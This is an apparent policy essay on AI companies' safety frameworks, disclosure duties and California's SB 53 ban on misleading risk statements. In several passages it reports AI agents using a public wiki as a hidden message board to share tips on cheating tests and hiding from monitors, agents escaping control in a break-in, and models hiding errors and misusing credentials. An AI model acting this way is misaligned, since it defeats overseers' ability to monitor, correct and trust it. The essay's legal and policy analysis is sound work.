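Unclear words caused trouble in every case, and the most important may be ones that nobody disputed at first. Suppose OpenAI had agreed that GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards meeting the "High standard". OpenAI and its critics would then have argued about whether its monitoring was sufficient, because its framework says that safeguards meet that standard if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called this "super vague" and pointed out that the same requirement would suit any level of capability.

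Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards in an appendix but warns that many of the techniques need more research, so a fixed list might have committed it to methods that don't work. But OpenAI could have defined "large-scale" by the number of staff using a model or the amount of computing power they use.

Companies also set thresholds before anyone knows how to test whether a model has reached them. OpenAI's description of Critical captures a real danger, but a model would have to attack many well-defended systems to demonstrate it fully. xAI chose a threshold that is easy to measure and got a clear result, but the test has little to do with the worst dangers. A company could combine the two approaches by describing the danger and naming test results that will count as reaching it unless the company can show otherwise. OpenAI already sets score thresholds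 for its automated tests, but a model that exceeds them only "may" have reached the capability, and the final determination depends on "holistic judgment".

In the first three disputes, the company explained how it read its commitment only when it released the model or after someone had complained. By then it had a strong interest in one answer. Something similar happened with OpenAI's Critical threshold. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached it, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). New knowledge is a good reason to revise a framework, but a clarification is much more convincing when the company doesn't yet know which of its models will benefit.

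Nobody outside the company could give a binding answer before release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. All of these people have an interest in the company's success, even if they also take safety seriously. The attorney general is independent, but SB 53 gives the office no role in approving a release. The alleged gap in Google's reporting lasted only seven days, too short for an investigation to make any difference to the people using the model.

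A state could let companies ask for a ruling in advance. Similarly, a firm can describe a planned transaction to the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and ask whether they would recommend enforcement action. An AI company could ask whether a High rating alone required certain safeguards, and publish the answer. OpenAI could then have raised the ambiguity before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The agency would need technical staff who could reply within days, and a company might not ask if it was confident of its own reading or afraid of the answer.

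### Three ways to read an unclear promise

SB 53 contains no guidance on how to interpret a safety framework. A court could borrow from contract law, although a framework isn't quite a contract, because the company writes it alone and owes compliance to the state. The court could take any of three approaches, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much the outcome depends on which one it chooses.

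Under a **plain reading**, the words mean what a sensible reader of the whole document would take them to mean. The safeguards column sets only one condition for the misalignment safeguards, large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI can fairly reply that each safeguard is meant to address the risk beside it, so if that risk arises only when a model is autonomous, a model without autonomy doesn't need the safeguard.

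Two other passages weaken that reply. A separate table on long-range autonomy lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response for models with High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. If this applies to every High model, GPT-5.3-Codex needed the report whether or not it was autonomous. If it applies only to autonomous models, it already covers the combination OpenAI had in mind, and the separate requirement for cybersecurity adds little. OpenAI could object that a "potential" response isn't a commitment and that documents like this often contain repetition.

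The appendix on misalignment is more damaging to OpenAI. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims a company can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient, and it suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. A lack of autonomy is therefore a way to meet the requirement, which OpenAI would have to demonstrate, not a reason the requirement never applied. OpenAI had substitute tests and its experts' judgment but, by its own account, no robust test. On the plain reading, it probably broke its commitment if it used the model internally on a large scale.

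**The company's stated intent.** One way to judge the commitment is by what OpenAI meant when it wrote the framework. OpenAI has clearly stated what it meant, and the phrase "in conjunction with" supports its account. The people who drafted a technical document may well know its purpose better than an outsider comparing columns of a table.

But OpenAI gave that answer in the same document that announced the release, when the other answer would have meant delaying the model or admitting a breach. Drafts, internal guidance or minutes from April 2025 would be far better evidence of what OpenAI meant. Contract law generally gives little weight to a meaning that one party kept to itself, since other people could rely only on the published words. If a court accepted OpenAI's later explanation without such records, any company could avoid a breach by announcing it had meant something else.

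Even this approach doesn't fully clear OpenAI, because it would establish only that the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. The parties would still have to argue about whether the model had it.

**Reading ambiguity against the drafter.** Courts sometimes resolve doubts about a contract's meaning against the party that wrote it, particularly in insurance policies and other standard forms that customers can't negotiate. They usually do this only when other methods have failed to settle the meaning. There is a strong case for reading safety frameworks this way, because the company chooses every word and can correct mistakes at any time. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, so under this rule GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed the safeguards.

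A serious objection to using this rule for penalties is that courts often interpret penal laws in favor of the accused, because people should be able to know in advance what will get them punished. A company that honestly followed one reasonable reading of its framework has a claim to the same treatment. An official could therefore use the stricter reading to tell a company what to do from then on, but seek penalties only if the company's own reading was unreasonable or it had no good evidence for the facts it relied on.

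The rule would also encourage companies to write more precisely. OpenAI, for example, would have a reason to define "large-scale" and to state plainly whether autonomy is a condition. But the rule works only on ambiguous promises. If a company promised misalignment safeguards "where we judge them appropriate", a court would have no ambiguity to hold against it.

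## The case for requiring truthful statements about capabilities and risks

Several disputes about broken commitments depended on facts that only the company had, such as which model Google's Deep Think was running on in February 2026. Outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for such facts, and companies often gain by misleading them. This is the main reason for a legal duty to speak truthfully, which would apply even to a company that had promised nothing.

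### The information gap

Customers can try an AI company's released models and anyone can read the system cards, but only the company sees its unreleased models, its complete test results and most of what goes wrong during training. Legislators deciding whether to regulate the company, and investors deciding what it is worth, therefore have to rely largely on what it publishes.

On June 4, 2024, about two weeks after the Seoul summit, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. At the time, companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else, and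 the signatories did not trust every company to share it voluntarily.

The letter's thirteen signatories are a tiny part of the industry, and eight had already left the companies concerned, but they had seen the information they were describing. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which fits the letter's complaint that staff feared retaliation. The signatories asked companies to let employees raise concerns about risk. They did not propose a law against false statements, but they noted that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct. Outlawing false safety claims would therefore bring some of their concerns within those protections.

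The state laws have since narrowed the gap, but an incident in 2026 showed how much companies can still withhold. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors, according to independent researchers cited in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

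OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, after journalists reported it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face break-in. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the break-in, asking whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

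Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Kanchwala wrote in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the incidents involved unreleased models that hid errors and misused credentials, among other things. Outsiders could not test those models themselves.

### Reasons to misstate in both directions

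AI companies want investors and customers to think their models are very capable. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its livestream included badly drawn bar charts and a slide with wrong numbers. Chief executive Sam Altman blamed tired staff working late, according to Peters, Robertson and Warren's news feed for The Verge. The mistake shows that a wrong claim about a model can reach a large audience before outsiders can check it. Altman's explanation is plausible, and the mistake is no evidence of deliberate hype. The wider claim that AI companies exaggerate to raise money is an allegation, though the motive is obvious.

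With regulators, the company has the opposite incentive, because admitting that a model is dangerous can mean delays and expensive safeguards. Karnofsky described the resulting pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities. The wiki incident is a documented case of a company withholding bad news, but the company's reasons are disputed. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial doesn't address the accusation about executives.

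Critics also allege that companies overstate danger, either to make their products sound powerful or to encourage strict rules that would burden smaller rivals. Darren Kimura's warning about a "moat" concerned the second motive, although the break-in that prompted OpenAI's request was real. Anyone who believes these critics has good reason to support a rule requiring truthful statements, provided it covers exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance.

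A company can even have incentives to both overstate and understate the same ability. It might tell customers that its model finds software flaws as well as a skilled engineer does, and tell officials that the model gives attackers little help. Both statements could be defensible if the company had blocked the model from helping attackers, but otherwise at least one would probably be misleading.

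### Why careful companies might be expected to speak up

A careful company wants people to know it is careful, so companies may reveal the truth without a law requiring disclosure. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that they will under certain conditions.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say nothing, but cannot lie. A sensible buyer will assume that a silent seller's box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer will assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

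The same reasoning applies to risk. Suppose an AI company's risk level is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, where 4 is the most dangerous. Each company knows its own level, can prove it at no cost and wants to look as safe as possible. At first, the public assumes a silent company has average risk.

| Levels of the silent companies | Level the public assumes | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
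| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | Companies at 1 and 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.5 | Companies at 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Nobody |

Companies at 1 and 2 disclose because they are safer than the 2.5 that the public assumes. The public then knows that any silent company is at 3 or 4 and assumes 3.5. Companies at 3 now look worse than they are, so they disclose too. Only companies at 4 stay silent, so the public can infer that any silent company is at 4.

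Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer. The buyer assumes anything the salesman withholds is bad news, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary when disclosure is free. He assumed throughout that sellers could not lie, and warned readers to treat the conclusion "with extreme caution" where disclosure is costly.

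### Where the argument breaks down

If outsiders cannot check claims and nobody punishes lies, every company will claim to be at level 1, even one at level 4. The public will learn nothing from these claims and go back to assuming that every company is at 2.5. A company that has spent heavily to reach level 1 then gets no credit for it. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor who boasts of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world", since nobody has defined "best", and a company's claim that its model is "safe" has the same problem.

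Grossman's remedy for claims that buyers can't check is a warranty. A warranty costs more to honor if the product is bad, so a seller who refuses to offer one looks suspicious. This works for a car that may break down, but it would work poorly for an AI model that may help cause thousands of deaths, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns and most of the victims would not be its customers.

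Disclosure also takes staff time, may help competitors and can attract lawsuits. Suppose these drawbacks are as bad for a company as looking 0.6 points riskier. Companies at 1 and 2 still end up disclosing. The public then assumes 3.5 for those that remain silent, so a company at 3 would gain only 0.5 by disclosing. It stays silent, and nobody can tell it from a company at 4. If the drawbacks outweigh a 1.5-point improvement, even a company at 1 has no reason to disclose first, and the public continues to assume 2.5 for everyone.

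The argument also requires the audience to know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are eight companies, two at each level, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The tested companies at 1 and 2 disclose their results. The other six are silent, and their average level is 17 divided by 6, or about 2.8. The tested companies at 3 and 4 now prefer to stay silent, because the public can't distinguish them from companies that have no results to report. OpenAI's silence about the wiki was similarly uninformative, because hardly anyone outside the company knew there was anything to disclose until researchers found the edits.

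Even truthful companies can choose which facts to report. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the many facts the salesman knows, and found that the salesman reports the most favorable ones. A system card with fifty test results may impress a busy legislator who doesn't know which tests are missing. An AI company's audiences also want different things. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns companies that are unsure what their audience prefers. A high score on a hacking test might please a customer and alarm a regulator, so a company could easily decide not to publish it.

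People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the players on the other side were not skeptical enough about what was withheld, and needed repeated feedback to learn to be. The public will get very little feedback about catastrophic risks, and learning this way would require a series of catastrophes.

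### A duty not to lie

The least demanding duty would forbid a company from making claims about its models that it knows are false or has no reasonable basis for believing. Even the optimistic theory depends on a similar rule. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that the 1981 result holds only if antifraud laws are strong enough to limit sellers to truthful statements.

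The duty to be truthful helps careful companies as well as the public. If a company at level 4 risks a large penalty for claiming to be at level 1, the claim is more believable from a company that really is at level 1. The burden is also very small, since a company that can't make a truthful claim can stay silent.

The obvious objection is that companies may be honestly uncertain about capabilities and risks. Penalties for careful estimates that turn out to be wrong would push companies towards vagueness or silence, as they would with the forecasts that the EU's Code of Practice requires. In the example with four risk levels, the fear of being sued adds to the cost of disclosure, and a cost of only 0.6 was enough to silence companies at level 3.

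The law can avoid most of this harm by judging a company on what it knew and believed when it spoke. A company that privately thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model could help build a weapon is allowed to say so, even if the model later proves harmless, but is not allowed to say there is no such chance. Protecting honest mistakes is therefore fair to companies and necessary for the duty to work.

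### A duty not to mislead by omission

A company can also deceive people with true statements. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of dangerous biology questions before the company adds safeguards and 5% afterwards. If the company publishes only the 5% figure, readers may think the model knows little about the subject. But anyone who gets around the safeguards, or removes them after stealing the model's weights, may have access to most of that knowledge. If the company publishes only the 80% figure, readers will overestimate the help an ordinary user can get.

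In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that leading companies rarely tested their models both before and after applying safety mitigations, and that the results they published were often too vague to inform policy. They recommended requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies. A duty not to mislead by omission would achieve part of this, because a company that had both sets could not use one to create an impression that it knew the other would correct. But the duty would not require a company that had run only one of the tests to run the other.

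It is hard to decide how much a company should have to add. Every summary leaves something out, so a company worried about being sued may publish everything it has. Grossman raised this objection to the broad disclosure rules in American securities law, arguing that sellers who fear being sued over a missing fact disclose so much that buyers can no longer pick out what matters. A 400-page system card could hide a bad result as effectively as a short one that omits it.

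Lawmakers can limit the problem by tying the duty to what the company has chosen to discuss. If a company says a model did badly on a biology test, it must disclose if it tested only the version with safeguards, but it need not describe every other test it ran. A standard format for the main results would also help, because readers would notice a blank space. With those limits, the case for this duty is nearly as strong as the case for banning lies, since a ban on lies alone is easy to evade.

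Neither duty would necessarily have made OpenAI reveal the wiki incident, because a company that says nothing doesn't lie or create a false impression. OpenAI would have broken the second duty only if it had made a statement, for example about the Hugging Face break-in, that led people to think it knew of no similar cases.

### A duty to volunteer what the company believes

The most demanding duty would require a company to disclose important information about risk even if nobody has asked for it. This could cover facts, such as incidents and test results, and beliefs, such as how dangerous the company's experts expect the next model to be.

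Grossman, who was generally skeptical of mandatory disclosure, accepted that it seems useful when buyers have "no idea of what to ask". The public was in that position before the wiki incident came to light. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover incidents like it. OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for reporting them, but Johnston wanted a law that would apply to the next incident "regardless of which company it originates from".

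Companies' beliefs about their future models matter because governments need time to prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that before a large training run starts, companies report how capable they expect the model to be and whether it may approach a risk threshold. They could also report the planned dates and computing power. Officials could then check the answers against one another. If a company forecast a modest model but planned to use far more computing power than before, officials could ask why. Government cybersecurity staff and outside testers could also prepare before the model was finished.

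Honest uncertainty is a more serious objection to requiring companies to disclose risks than to banning lies, because an unsure company can't stay silent. A company may also have no single estimate to report. Its safety team might put the chance of a serious accident at 10% while its executives put it at 1%. The company could report both figures and the reasons for the disagreement, which would give officials more information than an average would. But staff who know the government will read their estimates may stop writing them down. Requiring companies to answer specific questions at set times would reduce this problem, though a cautious employee could still give a bland answer.

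Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports that when the employees published their letter in 2024, OpenAI replied that it had to protect its technology from disclosures that could help malicious actors. Some information is dangerous to disclose, such as the exact method for getting around a safeguard. Belfield suggests that a company could tell the public whether its security meets its commitments, and give the details of its defenses only to trusted bodies, such as its home government.

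Governments can leak too. *Frontier AI Regulation (2023)* recommends that they collect only the information they clearly need, keep it for a limited time and let few officials see it. Confidential reporting also leaves voters and investors uninformed, so it should be the exception. Some incidents need no secrecy. Announcing that agents had used a wiki to share cheating tips would have taught attackers little, especially since the edits were already on a public website.

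Belfield acknowledges that training dates, computing power and data can reveal a company's costs and release plans to its competitors. The damage is smaller if every competitor has to disclose the same things, but the leading company would still reveal more than it learned, and foreign companies outside the law would get the information without disclosing any of their own. Reporting confidentially to a government would avoid most of this damage. Belfield also notes an allegation that some companies keep their training data secret because disclosure could reveal copyrighted material and help people sue them.

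The objection about administrative burden is weaker for the largest developers. Belfield points out that a company planning an expensive training run already knows when and how it will conduct it, and that writing this down costs a small fraction of what the run costs.

Defining what a company must volunteer is harder. OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki partly by saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident doesn't fit neatly into either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. A list of reportable events will miss new kinds of misbehavior, while a duty to report anything important could produce the excessive paperwork that Grossman feared. Lawmakers could combine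 a short list with a requirement to report any other incident in which a model evades its developer's controls and affects outsiders' systems. This would have covered the wiki incident without requiring OpenAI to publish every failed test.

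## How a ban on false or misleading statements works

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its own safety framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the text, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

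### Which companies and statements it covers

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to developers of any size, but the act's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), authorizes fines only for large ones. The attorney general might still be able to act against smaller developers under California's older unfair competition law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

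Suppose a smaller developer voluntarily publishes a safety policy and falsely claims to follow it. The rule about framework compliance doesn't apply because the company is too small. But if the policy deals with catastrophic risk, the claim is also a statement about how the company manages that risk, so the ban still covers it.

The ban applies wherever the company makes the statement, including in a system card, a sales presentation or a podcast. It doesn't specify when an employee's statement counts as the company's. A chief executive's interview almost certainly counts, but an engineer's post from a personal account probably doesn't, at least until the company repeats it.

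The ban covers only statements about the company's own frontier models. An executive can falsely claim that a rival's model could design a virus, or that AI in general never could, without breaking this rule. The definition of catastrophic risk also has exclusions, listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, including one for information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general type. A company might therefore truthfully deny that its model poses a catastrophic risk even though the model answers alarming questions, if the answers only repeat what is in a textbook.

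The ban covers exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance. A company that invented a threat to make its model sound powerful would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. It could try the technical defence that an invented risk falls outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a "foreseeable and material" risk. A court would probably reject this, because the most natural reading of the ban covers any statement about catastrophic risk, whether or not the risk is real.

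### What the attorney general must prove

A statement is false if it conflicts with the facts. It can be misleading even if every word is true, as when a company publishes only the results of tests run with safeguards in place.

The false or misleading part must also be material, a term that the section containing the ban does not define. In securities cases, American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider a fact important. A California court could adapt that test, but it would have to decide whose judgement matters. A small rise in a model's knowledge of pathogens might matter a great deal to a public health official but not at all to a business buying a coding tool. The sensible choice is the judgement of the people the company was addressing, though that group includes nearly everyone when the statement is on a website.

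The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company knew its statement was false. The company's state of mind matters mainly for the exception, which doesn't cover a sincere but careless statement. Lawmakers added the exception late, in a set of changes meant to answer the bill's opponents.

The section doesn't specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts usually put that burden on the party relying on an exception. If they do so here, a company claiming the exception will have to produce the test results and internal messages that show what it knew.

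### Three invented statements

**"Our model adds no meaningful bioweapons risk."** Suppose a company announces this after asking 80 novices to each write a plan for producing a known pathogen. Half could use its model, and half could use only the internet. Experts judged 12 of the 40 plans written with the model to be workable (30%), and 8 of the other 40 (20%), a difference of 10 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +29 points, so the model might give no help at all, or it might more than double a novice's chance of success.

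The ban covers this statement whatever the company's size. The statement would be difficult to prove false, because the trial doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but easier to prove misleading. A flat denial implies that the company has ruled the risk out, and its own trial shows that it hasn't. The attorney general would need the trial report and evidence of who had read it. Materiality should not be hard to prove, since officials and customers could easily act on such a claim.

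The company could argue that "meaningful" is a matter of judgement, or that it had other good evidence. If its safeguards reliably blocked requests about pathogens, the claim might be reasonable for the released product, but less so if someone could steal the model's weights. An executive who never asked the testing team might sincerely believe the claim, but would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable. The company could have avoided the problem by announcing that its trial found no clear effect and was too small to rule one out.

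**"We follow our framework in full."** Suppose a large developer's framework promises outside red-teaming before every release, but the company skipped it for one model. The words "in full" make the statement easy to disprove if the framework really required the safeguard. Whether a framework requires a safeguard can cause much argument, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered its critics by saying it was confident in its compliance, which is a milder statement of the same kind. If a court adopted the critics' reading of the framework, OpenAI could still rely on the exception by showing that its own reading was honest and reasonable.

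Whether the omission was material depends on the safeguard. Few people would have changed a decision if they had learned that Anthropic finished an evaluation three days late in 2024. A lack of outside red-teaming could matter much more to a customer or a legislator.

The company has a good defence if its internal records wrongly listed the red-teaming as complete and the person who made the statement had reason to trust them, but a poor one if nobody checked. The exception covers only the statement, so the company could still be penalised for skipping the red-teaming. That breaches the duty to comply with the framework, and SB 53 has no good-faith exception to that duty.

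Such a case can be more complicated if the claim was true when the company put it on its website and became false months later, when staff skipped the safeguard. SB 53 forbids making a false statement but does not expressly require a company to correct a statement that later becomes false. But if the company repeats the claim in its next system card, it makes a new statement.

The ban probably doesn't cover a statement like "Our model will outperform any scientist next year." The claim is about capability, not catastrophic risk, and the model may not exist yet, so it is hard to describe as one of the company's frontier models. A prosecutor could argue that a model better than every scientist would also be better than every weapons scientist, but by that reasoning nearly any boast about a model's intelligence would be a statement about catastrophic risk.

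The context could change the answer. This reply would be much closer to a statement about catastrophic risk if an executive gave it to a legislator who had asked how soon the company's models might help build biological weapons. The attorney general still couldn't prove it false before the year was over. The best evidence would be that the executive didn't believe it, for example because the company's internal forecasts put that ability ten years away. The company could defend itself with forecasts that honestly supported the date.

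### What the ban leaves out

Most false claims about capability fall outside the ban, including inflated scores in mathematics or programming. Cybersecurity is an awkward exception, because the ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. A company that understated this ability in order to reassure officials could be misleading them about catastrophic risk.

Complete silence is outside the ban too, so OpenAI didn't breach it merely by keeping quiet about its agents' use of a German wiki.

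The ban also doesn't cover harms that are widespread but individually small. Suppose a company falsely claims that criminals can't use its model for fraud, and criminals then use it to take $500 from each of four million people. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold in SB 53, but the damage must come from a single incident, and the act covers theft by a model only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would usually fall outside the ban for similar reasons.

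*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, thinks that was a mistake. But whether the ban covers a company's earlier statements doesn't depend on the size of the incident. A company that promises the public it keeps dangerous models under strict control is arguably describing how it manages catastrophic risk, even if the failure that proves it wrong does only modest damage.

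California made an allegation of this kind in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which don't depend on SB 53's threshold for catastrophe.

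### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act, according to the National Law Review's summary. That rule would not have applied to the bioweapons claim if a company made it in an interview, and if the claim appeared in one of those documents, the state would have had to prove that the company knew it was wrong. However, the original rule expressly covered omissions, which SB 53 reaches only when they make a statement misleading.

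The amendment replaced this with California's ban and exception, almost word for word, as the text of New York Senate bill S. 8828 and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) show. Unlike the old rule, the new one applies to interviews and doesn't require proof of knowledge, but it no longer expressly mentions omissions.

Illinois uses the same wording but adds an annual audit, which must cover compliance with the whole section that contains the ban. An independent auditor with access to unredacted documents will therefore have to consider whether the company's statements were true. The act doesn't specify how much the auditor must check. Auditors routinely do work like comparing a system card with the underlying test results, but they don't normally check a year of interviews and social media posts. The audits start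 in 2028, so nobody is assigned to check the company's statements during the act's first year.

Both states also have a narrower rule for the disclosure statements that large developers must file. A company that gives false information in one can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the information. The good-faith exception doesn't cover these filings, but they mostly contain names, addresses and owners, which a company can easily check.

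The European rule covers statements to the regulator rather than to the public. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently answers a Commission request for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

| | California, amended New York act and Illinois | Original New York act | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
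|---|---|---|---|
| Where the statement appears | Anywhere | Documents produced under the act | Answers to the Commission's requests |
| Subject | Catastrophic risk, its management and framework compliance | Whatever those documents contain | Whatever the Commission validly asks about |
| Leaving things out | Only if it makes a statement misleading | Covered expressly | Incomplete answers covered expressly |
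| Fault | None to prove, but an exception for good-faith, reasonable statements | Knowledge | Intention or negligence |

The European and American rules treat fault similarly, since an honest but careless mistake can lead to a penalty under either. They differ much more on whether a company can stay silent. The Commission can ask what a company's bioweapons trial found, and an answer that leaves out the confidence interval may be incomplete. In California, the company can avoid the subject in public, except where another part of the state's act requires a report. But Article 101, the European rule, doesn't cover a false claim in a podcast unless the company repeats it to the Commission.

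### Whether the ban rewards silence

A company that never talks about catastrophic risk can't be penalised for saying something false about it. One commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban therefore gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The commenter thought the effect would be worst when the truth was unpopular, and gave COVID-19 as a comparison.

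The objection is stronger than it first appears, because companies often gain less from candour than from false reassurance, so a ban can deter the first without deterring the second. Suppose a researcher's frank estimate of risk, given on a podcast, is worth $50,000 to the company in goodwill, while an investigation would cost $10 million in legal fees and lost time, even if the company won. If the podcast has a 1% chance of provoking an investigation, the expected cost is $100,000, so the company doesn't let the researcher appear. A false reassurance might be worth $5 million in sales. With a 20% chance of an investigation that also ends in a $1 million fine, its expected cost is $2.2 million, so a cynical company still makes it.

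If an honest speaker's chance of being investigated falls to 0.1%, the frank estimate has an expected cost of only $10,000 and is worth giving. The good-faith exception should help lower that chance. A researcher who gives a sincere estimate, explains it and admits the uncertainty has a strong claim to the exception. Officials also have more reason to investigate false reassurance than an excessive warning, though a hostile attorney general could use the ban against a company whose warnings were politically unwelcome.

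The exception works less well for casual conversation, because people rarely keep a record of why an offhand remark was reasonable. A cautious company may ask its lawyers to approve every public comment on risk, which would make the comments blander.

Compulsory reports limit how much a large developer can gain by keeping quiet, because it must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results whenever it deploys a new frontier model. The Assembly committee's analysis compares this with the history of tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Those companies could have obeyed a ban on lying by saying nothing, which a duty to report would have prevented. In the LessWrong discussion, a participant called tlevin similarly argued that the penalty for bad-faith falsehoods does more good than harm as long as companies must also make sufficiently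 detailed statements about risk.

The other reader replied that reports don't help with podcasts and blog posts, where companies still have an incentive to keep quiet. This is correct, and the reports also have gaps. A summary can be vague, and a company that does fewer assessments has fewer results to summarise. The committee also noted that system cards vary so much in detail that some models may falsely appear safer than others. Smaller developers don't have to report on risk, but they also have less to fear from the ban, because SB 53 sets no fine for them.

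Companies' conduct since January 2026 gives some support to both sides. In February, OpenAI admitted in a system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and Anthropic committed to regular Risk Reports. A company determined to say as little as possible would have done neither. But OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for weeks, and Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53, published just before the ban took effect, was thinner than its voluntary policy. Embarrassment is enough to explain OpenAI's silence, though, and the legal duty to follow a framework is a more likely reason for a thin one than the ban on false statements.

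A better test would compare each company's statements about catastrophic risk before and after January 2026, using its claims about ordinary capabilities as a control, since the ban doesn't cover most of those claims. If companies had become vaguer about catastrophic risk but stayed as precise about programming scores, the new law would be a likely cause, though it would be hard to separate the ban's effect from that of the framework duty, which began on the same day.

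Lawmakers could keep the ban for all statements but protect honest estimates when the speaker makes the uncertainty clear. The researcher on the podcast could then speak with little fear of an investigation, and the company that hid its inconclusive trial would still have to answer for its denial. This would be better than returning to New York's original approach of applying the ban only to official documents. That approach would remove most of the pressure on people speaking on podcasts, but a company could then make the false bioweapons claim in an interview, where far more people would hear it.

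## Enforcing safety claims through consumer and securities law

Companies can face penalties under older laws for false safety claims or broken safety promises, even where no AI statute applies. Consumer protection law forbids businesses from deceiving customers, and securities law forbids them from deceiving investors. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026): "No law has an AI exemption." It is less clear how well laws written for advertisements and share sales fit companies' claims about catastrophic risk.

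### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, can act against any "unfair or deceptive" business practice. Under the policy statement it adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
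3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when the tool had scored 53% in a test.

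An AI company deceives its business customers if it tells them that outside experts test every model before release and then releases one they haven't tested. A reasonable customer would believe the claim, and some would have chosen another supplier if they had known the truth. This is deception even if no statute required the tests and nobody was hurt. A promise about the future can deceive in the same way, because customers will take "we will test every model" to mean that the company intends to do so and has made arrangements for it.

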